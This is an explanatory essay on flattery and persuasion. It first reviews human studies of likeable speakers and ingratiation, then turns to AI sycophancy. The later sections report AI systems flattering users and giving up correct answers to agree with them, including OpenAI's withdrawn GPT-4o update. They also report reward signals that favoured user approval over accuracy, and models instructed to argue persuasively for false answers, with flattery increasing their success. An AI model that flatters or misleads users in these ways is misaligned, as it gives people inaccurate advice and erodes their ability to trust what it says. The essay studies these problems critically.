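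Psychologists who study these judgements count apparent trustworthiness as part of warmth, along with friendliness and sociability. That may accurately describe how people form impressions, but a friendly consultant is not necessarily honest. Suppose that 80% of honest consultants are friendly at a first meeting, as are 95% of strategic ones, who have more reason to make the effort. By Bayes' rule, a friendly opening should slightly lower the odds that the consultant is honest, multiplying them by 0.84, while a gruff opening should multiply them by four. A real council would be right to hesitate before trusting a gruff consultant that much, because he might simply dislike its members, a possibility the calculation leaves out.

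### Liking, complying and believing

The friendly opening might make the councillors like the consultant more, grant a request such as moving his item up the agenda, or believe that the new bridge will last sixty years. One of these can happen without the others. People buy raffle tickets from neighbours they find tiresome, and they can be fond of an uncle without believing what he says.

Studies of compliments often measure only liking or compliance. In *Ingratiation and Gratuity* (2007), for example, John Seiter found that restaurant customers left bigger tips when the server complimented them. That is good evidence that compliments can affect what people do, but it doesn't show that they affect what people believe, such as whether customers accept a server's claim that the fish is fresh.

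### A likeable speaker with few arguments

Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980) measured whether people accepted a claim. In the first experiment, 183 students at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator. He called undergraduates either responsible and mature or irresponsible and immature, then gave two or six arguments for a position that most students disagreed with. The position was either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch to a trimester system. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, and others expected to discuss a different one.

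The table shows how far students moved towards his position on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had read about the other topic.

| Students and speaker | Six arguments | Two arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss it, likeable speaker | 2.79 | 2.20 |
| Expected to discuss it, unlikeable speaker | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| Did not expect to, likeable speaker | 3.16 | 1.98 |
| Did not expect to, unlikeable speaker | 1.41 | 0.95 |

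Students who did not expect to discuss the topic moved 2.59 points on average for the likeable administrator and 1.18 for the unlikeable one, and the number of arguments made no significant difference. Among students who did expect to discuss it, six arguments persuaded more than two, and likeability made no significant difference. This pattern resembles the one Petty and colleagues found for expert speakers. The evidence for it is weaker than it seems, because an effect can be significant in one group and not in another by chance. When Chaiken tested directly whether the two groups responded differently, the p-values were about 0.25.

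The averages for messages with two arguments also don't quite fit the pattern. Even students who expected a discussion moved much further for the likeable administrator (2.20 points) than for the unlikeable one (0.48). This is only a hint, because each average comes from just 20 to 26 students and the test for this more complicated pattern was only marginally significant. But Chaiken suggested, when discussing her second experiment, that people who want to judge the content may rely on the speaker when a message has too little content to judge. The council may be in that position, because it has a lot at stake and the consultant has given it one unsupported figure.

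The administrator seemed likeable because he praised the students' own group, so the experiment tested praise as much as warmth. Students who read the praise also thought him more expert, trustworthy, sincere and unbiased. The more expert he seemed, the more they tended to change their opinions (the correlation was 0.29 among students who did not expect a discussion and 0.25 among those who did), but how warm and friendly he seemed did not reliably predict opinion change. Perhaps the students thought that a man who appreciated undergraduates must have good judgement. Chaiken warned against treating the result as an effect of liking alone.

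About ten days later, someone phoned the students for what they thought was a campus opinion survey. Among those who had read the likeable administrator and had not expected a discussion, opinion change had shrunk by over a third, from 2.59 points to 1.65. Those who had expected a discussion had kept theirs. If the council behaved like the students with little at stake, the consultant might lose some of the advantage before a vote two weeks later.

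In the second experiment, 80 students at the University of Toronto read a speech in favor of the trimester system. One group read five arguments from an administrator who had insulted them and their city, and the other read a single argument from one who had praised both. Students who thought the change could not come for several years moved 4.68 points after the single argument and 2.18 after the five. Students who thought it could come soon moved 2.78 and 3.73, a difference that was not significant. This time, the expected timing significantly changed how students responded to the two speeches. Students thought the administrator who praised them was warmer but less sincere, perhaps because of the praise or perhaps because he gave so little support for his proposal, yet those with little at stake still agreed with him more.

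Both experiments varied the number of arguments the speaker gave but not their quality. They show that a likeable speaker can persuade people with few arguments, but not necessarily with weak ones.

People's existing opinions may also matter. *The Effects of Source Credibility* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 54 datasets comparing credible speakers with less credible ones. Credibility mattered more to people with little ability or motivation to think about the message, but only if they had no earlier attitude to the topic and could not form one from the message itself. Even then, its effect faded quickly. The analysis did not cover liking, and it left out Chaiken's experiments because her article reported too few statistics. If liking works the same way, the consultant's charm should sway a distracted newcomer more than a distracted councillor who has defended the old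 bridge for years.

### What a flatterer gains

*Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) combined studies of ingratiation, which means trying to make people like you, for example by praising or agreeing with them. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on how people evaluated the ingratiator's performance, and a significantly stronger one on how much they liked the ingratiator. Neither outcome measures whether people believe what the ingratiator tells them, such as whether a manager believes what a flattering employee says about the sales figures.

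Pleasing the evaluator also seems to have a modest effect in job interviews. Levashina and colleagues found in 2014 that candidates' ratings in structured interviews correlated at 0.13 with tactics aimed at the interviewer, such as praise, and at 0.26 with self-promotion. An interviewer who has to score every candidate on the same questions may have less room to reward a compliment.

Gordon also found that the effect depended on how transparent the ingratiation was, whether it was aimed upwards or downwards in a hierarchy, and whether the person judging it was its target or an observer. Targets judge a flatterer more kindly than observers do, which Roos Vonk's *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002) attributes to people wanting to believe the good things they hear about themselves. If the consultant tells a councillor that she reads reports closely, she can enjoy the compliment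 only if she thinks he means it. A resident in the public seats gets nothing from believing it and can more easily ask why the consultant said it.

The resident may also be jealous. In 2013, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta published four experiments about a shopper who sees a salesperson compliment another customer's dress sense. According to their university, HKUST (2016), they argued that witnesses automatically compare themselves with the person being praised, feel envious and dislike the flatterer, even when nothing about the praise is suspicious. Witnesses who consider whether the salesperson was sincere may judge her more favourably, but the initial dislike remains as a gut reaction. Chan and Sengupta also argued that envy can lead witnesses to do what the salesperson wants even while they dislike her. The consultant's compliment could therefore win over some of the councillors and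 annoy the residents sitting behind them.

People can also enjoy praise they recognise as flattery. In *Sincere praise and flattery* (2023), participants received sincere praise, flattery or neutral comments from faces on a screen. They liked the sincere faces most, but they also liked the flattering faces more than the neutral ones and felt happier after hearing from them. The more participants craved praise, the less they preferred the sincere faces to the flattering ones (a correlation of −0.42, from statistics that imply only about 31 people).

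The consultant's compliment could also work in a way that none of these studies measured. A councillor who has just been praised for reading reports closely may not want to ask where the sixty-year figure came from, in case the answer was in the report.

### Praise with an obvious motive

Chan and Sengupta's earlier paper, *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), tested whether flattery works when its target can see through it. According to HKUST, 55 students read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. It was clearly impersonal and meant to make them spend money. The researchers compared answers the students gave within about five seconds with answers they gave in their own time. They took the quick answers to reflect the implicit attitude, an automatic evaluation, and the slower ones to reflect the explicit attitude, which people form after considering the store's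 motive.

The students' explicit attitude was less favourable than their implicit one, so they discounted the praise when they had time to think but still had a more favourable gut reaction. In another experiment described by HKUST (2010), the researchers tested which attitude guided behaviour by having participants choose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. The researchers' explanation is that the considered judgement was harder to recall by then, so the gut reaction guided the choice.

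This appears to conflict with Chaiken's finding that a likeable speaker's influence had faded after ten days. One explanation is that Chan and Sengupta's participants had an obvious reason to discount the leaflet and may have forgotten that reason before they forgot the pleasant feeling. Chaiken's students had less reason to be suspicious, since the administrator praised undergraduates in answer to an interviewer's question. Psychologists use the term "sleeper effect" for a message becoming more persuasive over time because people forget why they doubted it. Chaiken looked for one among students who had read the unlikeable administrator's message and found no sign of it. The studies also measured different outcomes, since choosing a coupon does not require believing a claim, whereas Chaiken's students had to judge whether the university should change its calendar.

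Quick answers are also an imperfect measure of gut reactions, because people can still think about a question in five seconds. But the test of actual choices makes it harder to dismiss the result as a product of the time limit.

Chan and Sengupta's work also gives some support to Vonk's explanation. They reasoned that if people enjoy flattery because it makes them feel good about themselves, those who already feel that way should respond to it less. Medical Economics reports that participants responded less favourably if they had practised self-affirmation and more favourably if they had criticised themselves. A councillor who has just heard an hour of complaints from residents might therefore be especially receptive to a compliment.

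### When people notice the motive

Flattery can backfire when people think about why someone is flattering them. Campbell and Kirmani (2000) varied how readily consumers judging a salesperson would think of an ulterior motive, and compared customers who were busy dealing with the salesperson with observers who had attention to spare. When the motive came to mind readily, both groups used what they knew about persuasion and saw the salesperson as less sincere. When it came to mind less readily, the busy customers were less likely than the observers to become suspicious.

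This suggests that targets also judge flatterers more kindly because they are distracted. A councillor thinking of a polite reply has less attention left for the consultant's motives than a resident who is only watching. Vanity and distraction could both contribute, but distraction alone doesn't easily explain Chan and Sengupta's result, because it is hard to see why self-affirmation would make someone less distracted.

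Campbell and Kirmani measured how people saw the salesperson, so the study doesn't establish whether those who were suspicious would have rejected a claim about the product or refused to buy it. The store flattery results are a reason not to assume they would have, because people noticed the motive and most still took the store's coupon three days later. A councillor might likewise recognise the consultant's flattery and still lean towards the consultant days later.

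People can also see a motive where there isn't one. Main's *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* reports that customers complimented before a purchase took the clerk's motive into account and reacted negatively. Those complimented after paying were also suspicious, although the clerk had nothing left to sell them. Main calls this the sinister attribution error. Peter Darke, who published related experiments with Main and Darren Dahl, told Florida State University (2007) that consumers are inclined to mistrust flattery before they enter a store.

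Darke and colleagues argued that suspicion of flattery can be automatic, while Chan and Sengupta found that the automatic reaction to it was favourable. Both could be right, because the first study concerned trust in a sales clerk and the second concerned liking for a store. Someone may be pleased by a compliment and also wary of the person who gave it.

An honest engineer impressed by the council's questions could wait until after the vote to say so, but Main's results suggest that some listeners would be suspicious even then.

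### Praise from a computer

In *Silicon Sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass tested whether people would be pleased by praise from a 1990s computer, which had no feelings about them and nothing to gain from pleasing them. The 41 participants worked on a task with a computer that gave them either praise or neutral feedback. Some of those who got praise believed that the computer was evaluating their work, while the experimenters told others that the praise had nothing to do with their performance.

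Participants who knew that the computer's praise carried no information about them still felt better than those who got neutral feedback. They also rated their own performance more highly, enjoyed the interaction more and thought better of the computer. They responded similarly to people who thought the praise was sincere. This result goes further than the department store experiment, where the compliment could conceivably have been true.

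The experiment had only 41 people in three groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference between sincere and insincere praise. It measured participants' mood, how they rated their own performance, and their regard for the computer. The higher self-ratings suggest that praise affected what participants believed about themselves, but none of these measures shows that they would have believed the computer about something else.

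Later studies partly support this. *Virtual Bystanders in a Language Lesson* reports that Johnson, Gardner and colleagues found people responded to a computer's flattery much as they do to a person's, but only if they had a lot of experience with computers. If the effect came from naivety, we would expect it to be weakest in experienced users, who should know best that a program does not mean what it says. They may have been comfortable enough with the machine to respond without thinking about what it was. The article also reports Lee's finding that flattery improved people's overall impression of a computer and their evaluation of its performance.

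Lee's result is more relevant to persuasion than a good mood is, because someone who thinks a computer performs well has a reason to rely on its answers. But the computer's praise was no evidence that it performed well, and people can think well of its performance without accepting a particular answer. The programs in Fogg and Nass's experiment gave only simple feedback on a task, whereas a language model can praise the specific argument a user has just typed, which may be harder to dismiss as a stock phrase.

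## Why do AI systems flatter, and what does it do to accuracy and judgement?

In the *Silicon Sycophants* study, researchers decided in advance when the computer would praise people. No one decides this for a modern chatbot such as ChatGPT. Its developer trains a language model on examples and ratings, and the model can learn to agree with people even though no one intended it. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an AI system's tendency to agree with or praise users more than the facts warrant. The term doesn't imply that the system has a motive, the way it does when applied to people.

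Suppose a councillor has heard the consultant and then asks an AI system, "I think the new bridge is cheaper because it lasts sixty years. Am I right?" A sycophantic reply would praise her reasoning. A better one would point out that the saving depends on the bridge lasting sixty years and ask where that figure came from.

### How ratings can reward agreement

Developers first train a language model on a very large collection of writing to predict text. They then turn it into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, the model generates several replies to the same message, and people choose the one they prefer. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which reply people would choose. The language model then generates more replies, the preference model scores them, and further training makes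 high-scoring replies more likely.

The ratings record what people liked, which is not always what was true. Suppose raters compare the two replies to the councillor. Those who can check the calculation choose the critical reply, and the rest choose the flattering one three times in four. The flattering reply then wins 15% of comparisons if 80% of raters can check the calculation, and 60% if only 20% can. Training on such ratings could produce a system that corrects people on easy questions and agrees with them on hard ones, where they are least able to notice a mistake.

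Sharma and colleagues (2023) gathered the main early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants admitted to mistakes they hadn't made, gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors. Sharma and colleagues also analysed existing data on human preferences and found that people were more likely to choose a reply if it matched the user's views. People and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic reply over a correct one. The researchers concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

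Later work suggests that the ratings favour agreement only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three sets of human choices with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the preference for agreement was often largest where the user deserved agreement. A preference for agreeable replies is therefore not always a preference for flattery, since a councillor who has done her sums correctly should be told so.

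A slight preference for sycophancy can still have a large effect, because training favours the replies that score highest. One simple way to use a preference model is to have the language model write several replies and keep the one with the top score. Suppose that 5% of a model's replies to some question are sycophantic, and that the preference model scores those replies above all the others. The best of 32 replies then has about an 81% chance of being sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when they selected replies with the preference model for Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant. It consistently picked more sycophantic replies than a comparison model designed not to favour them.

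### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which measure things like whether a reply is correct and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

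A hypothetical example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 5 and 9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If that weight falls to 60% and the scores stay the same, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

The new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. That trial was badly suited to catching sycophancy because it judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by which replies users preferred. It therefore measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded.

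OpenAI had earlier called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its explanation is plausible, but the update changed several things at once and OpenAI described its account as an early assessment, so the case doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Users had already complained by the time OpenAI admitted the sycophancy, so that admission is weak evidence of candour. Its admission that it had overruled its own testers is better evidence, since outsiders might never have learned of it.

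### Training a model only to be warm

A developer can also make a system more sycophantic without rewarding agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five language models from 2024, training them a little further on a small set of 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations. GPT-4o had rewritten each reply to sound warmer, with instructions to keep its meaning and factual accuracy. The researchers checked with a text-based measure and human raters that the fine-tuned models did sound warmer.

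They then asked the original and warm models the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In some versions of the questions, the user also expressed an emotion, described a relationship with the chatbot, or stated a wrong answer ("What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London"). The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

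| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The 11 points is the gap between the warm and original models' error rates when users stated a false belief. It isn't the full effect of false beliefs on the warm models, because the original models also made more errors when users stated one. The gap was already about 7 points on plain questions, so warmth made the models less accurate in general and roughly a further 4 points more likely to err when a user stated a false belief. Users' sadness widened the gap by about as much, even when they hadn't suggested a wrong answer. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

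Any further training might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest lost 8.6 points on one test. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but allowing for length reduced the average gap in error rates only from 7.43 points to 6.99. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without further training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

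These checks make it likely that something about the warm style caused the errors, but they don't show what. The warm rewriting may have tended to remove caveats and corrections, so that the models learned to leave them out. The cold rewriting would not reveal this, and the researchers compared a sample of only 50 rewritten replies with the originals. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in human writing, warmth often goes with softening hard truths, so a model that learns to be warm also learns to soften them. Both explanations could be right. Training a model on examples of friendly disagreement might make it both warm and accurate, but the experiment didn't try this.

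The abstract of the article, which *Nature* published in April 2026, reports a much larger effect, of 10 to 30 percentage points. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), gives the same range. Neither version explains how the range was calculated. It can't be the average for plain questions, since the averages for the four sets of questions ran from 4.9 to 8.6 points. It probably describes particular models under harder conditions. The graph of individual models shows Qwen-32b losing around 20 points in its worst conditions and GPT-4o losing well under 10. The average of 7.43 points is the better guide to how warmth affected these models on ordinary questions.

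When Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) announced the results, they described the top of the range as "up to 30% less accurate", which confuses percentages with percentage points. If a model's error rate rises from 12% to 19.4%, for example, that is an increase of 7.4 percentage points, about 60% more errors and about 8% fewer correct answers. All three figures are correct, but they give very different impressions.

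The published version strengthened the cold control by adding GPT-4o to the two models covered in the preprint. The share of conditions in which cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones fell from about 90% to 79%, but the direction of the result stayed the same.

### Do people decide worse after sycophantic advice?

A warm model can be less accurate than the original and still help someone who would otherwise have had no advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared chatbot advice with no advice. Each of their 1,500 participants faced ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger or what to expect from the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to their final choice.

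The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, people who talked to it ended up less committed to that leaning. Compared with no chat, talking to it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

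This is probably because the chatbot told people things they hadn't thought of. Suppose a participant already has three reasons for her leaning and none against it. If the chatbot repeats her three reasons and adds two against, most of its arguments favour her view, but the only new ones oppose it. In tasks with a correct answer, the conversation also made people somewhat more accurate (by 0.12 standard deviations).

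Sycophancy still had an effect. The more sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant. It brought people's choices together less than the ordinary chatbot did, though it did not push them significantly further apart than having no chat. Participants were mostly making decisions about tasks they had just been given in an experiment, so they may have been more willing to change their minds than someone asking a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister.

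### Quarrels, friends and advice

Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic AI made people more confident of their own position in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship, according to *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026). This is worrying because someone who asks for advice after an argument usually describes only one side of it, and the system can't ask the other person.

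Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiment is limited because it compared a sycophantic system with one designed to be the opposite. If people who talked to the sycophantic system were less willing to make peace, that system may have made them less willing, or the other system may have made its users more willing. People who got no advice might have resembled either group.

A larger project that Cheng also worked on, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), compared sycophantic AI with a neutral system that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Blame and willingness to make up are different outcomes, so this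 doesn't contradict Cheng's earlier result, but it suggests that part of that result may have come from the system that challenged people.

The project's main study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those with an AI system discussed personal matters with it every other day. At the end, people with the sycophantic system rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with others, but they felt almost as well understood by the AI system as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They were also nearly as inclined to take their problems to it as to friends and family.

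The fall in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. They think that people who always feel understood by a chatbot start to judge their friends by a higher standard. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap in feeling understood accounted for about 41% of the effect on satisfaction, which fits this explanation. But this kind of analysis can't fully rule out that people who were already growing dissatisfied with their friends also felt better understood by a chatbot.

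In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AI systems, then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic system. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging system tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. All three systems had the same instructions on tone, so people's preferences probably depended on how the systems treated their views rather than on how friendly they sounded.

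### Accuracy and approval

If people choose the system that agrees with them, their approval is a poor measure of accuracy. Naveed and Fain studied this conflict between approval and accuracy by giving one language model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas, or instructions on how to behave. The objective persona had to judge claims on their merits and hold its position unless the user gave it a reason to change. The soft-sycophantic persona had to be supportive and criticise very gently, and the hard-sycophantic one had to agree even when that made it less accurate. The baseline had no such instructions.

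The researchers first tested the personas without human users. They measured general knowledge with neutral questions, then asked other questions and repeatedly challenged the answers.

| Persona | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

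The two columns use different questions, so results can be compared only within each column. The personas knew about the same amount but differed greatly in how well they stuck to what they knew. The hard-sycophantic result is unsurprising, since that persona was instructed to give way. The baseline is more informative because it gave up many correct answers without being instructed to please anyone. It also took the user's side on 72% to 80% of questions in three tests of opinion, where an even-handed system would score about 50%.

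Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the personas: whether social media companies should moderate content more strictly, whether a four-day week should become standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. The objective persona scored 0.52 points lower than the baseline for trust, 0.78 lower for respectfulness and 0.64 lower for satisfaction, on a five-point scale and after statistical adjustment. It scored lower for respectfulness even though it had been instructed to be respectful. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly better than the baseline.

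This doesn't mean people preferred wrong answers. The policy questions had no agreed answers, and participants never saw how the personas performed when challenged. Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the persona expressed it.

It can even be reasonable to trust a system less because it disagrees. Suppose a councillor is 80% sure of her view on a yes-or-no question. A reliable adviser, who is right 90% of the time, would disagree with her 26% of the time, and one who guesses would disagree half the time. A disagreement should therefore roughly halve the odds that she is dealing with the reliable adviser rather than the guesser. But she may overlook a third possibility, an adviser who always agrees. Disagreement rules that adviser out, while agreement slightly raises the odds that she is dealing with that adviser rather than the reliable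 one.

The objective persona did not change how often people altered their opinions. People's confidence fell after 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, though this difference was only borderline significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever persona they used. The clearest difference between the personas was that people approved more of the less accurate ones.

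Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, but the ordinary one was already sycophantic. Together, the studies suggest that people like a system that mostly takes their side and gain little or nothing from one that always does. A company guided by its users' approval might then stop short of extreme flattery but would have little reason to remove the ordinary kind.

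The link between sycophancy and trust also depends on the form sycophancy takes. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people in three studies read conversations between a chatbot and someone else, and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's viewpoint without questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation). In the two studies that used the final scale, participants put less trust in chatbots that seemed more obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and more trust in those that seemed more excited (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust.

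The wording may explain part of the result for obsequiousness, because a reader who calls flattery "excessive" has already judged it unfavourably. The participants were also observers, and observers judge a flatterer more harshly than the person being flattered, who might not have found the praise excessive. Still, the near-zero result for agreement suggests that a system could agree with everything a user believes without losing trust, as long as it didn't flatter them excessively.

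### How sycophancy differs from persuasion

A persuader tries to move the audience towards his own claim, while a sycophantic system shifts towards the user's view. The consultant wants the council to choose a new bridge, but a sycophantic chatbot would support the new bridge when talking to a councillor who favours it and the repair when talking to her opponent.

It can still change what each of them believes. Suppose the councillor is 80% sure that the new bridge is cheaper, and an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time agrees with her. She should now be about 97% sure. A system that agrees with everyone should leave her at 80%. If she gives its agreement the same weight as the adviser's, she becomes much surer without having learned anything, and so does the opponent who wants the repair. Naveed and Fain report that in experiments by Rathje and colleagues, sycophantic conversations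 about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann add that in those experiments standard models had no such effect, while more explicitly sycophantic ones sometimes did.

Agreement may also earn trust that a system, or the company behind it, could later use. Sobel's false friend had to give accurate advice about small matters before his lie about a large one would work. A sycophantic system can skip that stage, because users who can't check its answers may take agreement as a sign of accuracy. If it has spent a month telling the councillor that she is right about drains and car parks, she may not ask for evidence when it recommends a builder. This is an inference from people's trust ratings and from whom they say they would ask for advice. None of these experiments tested whether people were more willing to accept a false claim from a system that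 had earlier agreed with them about something else.

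## Does warmth or flattery make an AI system more persuasive?

Suppose the consultant sets up an AI system to argue for the new bridge, and a councillor who prefers the repair starts talking to it. It could begin by telling her that she has thought about this more carefully than most people, or go straight to the costs. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which would work better. In one, an AI system was more likely to change people's minds when it flattered them. In the other, an AI system changed people's minds about as well after researchers removed much of the warmth from its messages.

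### Flattery in 3,563 conversations

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. In one question, a jar of sourdough starter doubles in size every day and is full on day ten, and people had to say whether it was half full on day five or day nine (the correct answer is day nine). The adviser was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, instructed to argue for one of the answers as persuasively as it could, even if that answer was false.

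The researchers used another model, GPT-5.5, to label which of 14 features each of the 3,563 conversations contained. A compliment on someone's intelligence or reasoning counted as flattery. A message counted as acknowledgement if it validated the person's point before correcting it, as in "I get why you'd think that, but". Two of the researchers had already labelled 140 conversations by hand. Their labels for both features agreed moderately well, and the model's labels agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with each other.

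The researchers then looked at conversations in which a model had argued against the person's own answer. The odds of persuading someone were 1.55 times as high in conversations with flattery as in similar ones without it. If a model persuades 70% of people without flattery, that corresponds to 78% with it. When the model's opening message contained the flattery, the odds ratio was 2.49, which would correspond to 85%.

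When the researchers tested acknowledgement alone, it predicted failure, with an odds ratio of 0.39. "I get why you'd think that" makes more sense as a reply to someone who is resisting, and people who resist are harder to persuade whatever the reply, so this result doesn't show that acknowledging someone's view backfires. When the researchers analysed the features together, including whether the person had disagreed or asked probing questions, acknowledgement no longer significantly predicted failure, and the odds ratio for flattery rose to 1.83.

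Models also acknowledged people's views more often when arguing for a false answer (odds ratio 1.68). Given how common the habit was overall, this would be consistent with models doing so in about 51% of conversations when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood. A listener who initially saw a 50% chance that the model was wrong should then raise it to about 55% after hearing an acknowledgment. An acknowledgment is therefore a very weak warning sign, even from a model told to defend whichever answer it was given.

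Jones and colleagues also report on "concession", by which they mean the model giving up its assigned answer. This happened in 4% of conversations, and the model's success rate in disagreements then fell from 71% to 8%. That doesn't test decoy concessions, in which a speaker admits a minor weakness but keeps arguing for the main claim. None of the 14 features recorded whether the model did this.

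Flattery also doesn't explain most of these models' persuasive advantage, though it may add to it. On the same questions, GPT-4.5 flattered people in 40% of conversations and GPT-5 in only 8%. Yet when GPT-5 disagreed with people in their first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. GPT-5 used mathematical arguments far more often than the human advisers did.

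### Taking the warmth out

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied belief in conspiracy theories. Across two experiments, 2,193 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system that argued against it, and then rated their confidence again. In the standard version of the first experiment, average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6.

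The researchers then changed the system's instructions to see which parts of its approach mattered. In one version, they told it to inform people and not to try to persuade them. In another, they told it to keep its replies as short as possible, which roughly halved their length. In a third, they told it to persuade without using evidence or reasoning. A second model rated the opening message of each conversation for 16 strategies, which the researchers combined into five scores. The rapport score covered validating the person, finding shared values and attending to the feelings behind the belief. The table shows how each version's scores differed from those of the standard version, in standard deviations.

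| Instructions | Facts and evidence | Rapport | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 10.9 |
| Inform, don't persuade | −0.17 | −1.42 | 11.6 |
| Keep it short | −0.35 | −1.12 | 13.8 |
| Persuade without facts | −1.90 | −0.03 | 3.8 |

The facts-only version's rapport fell by 1.42 standard deviations, roughly the distance from an average message to one in the bottom tenth, but the experiment found no detectable difference between its effect and the standard version's. The version without facts kept all its rapport and used more stories and appeals to empathy. For example, the AI asked people who doubted the official account of 9/11 to think about the victims and first responders. This version still lost about two-thirds of the effect. Naunov's advice to combine personal stories with respectful acknowledgement may work between acquaintances, but a similar approach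 did little here without the evidence.

The same pattern held across individual conversations. When the opening message scored one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence, belief fell by a further 4.9 points. A similar rise in rapport made almost no difference (−0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −2.2 to 1.9).

Costello and colleagues also varied how they introduced the conversation. They warned some people that the system would try to change their minds, and told others that the conversation was a debate. Belief fell by 9.1 points after the warning and 11.9 after the debate introduction, neither reliably different from the 10.9-point fall after the standard introduction. The warning may have raised people's guard, so that they checked the arguments more carefully but still found them convincing, or people may have already guessed what the system was for.

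In the second experiment, some people read a single message tailored to their theory instead of having a conversation. The message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. A single message can include kind words, but it can't build a relationship over several exchanges, so most of the effect doesn't depend on such a relationship.

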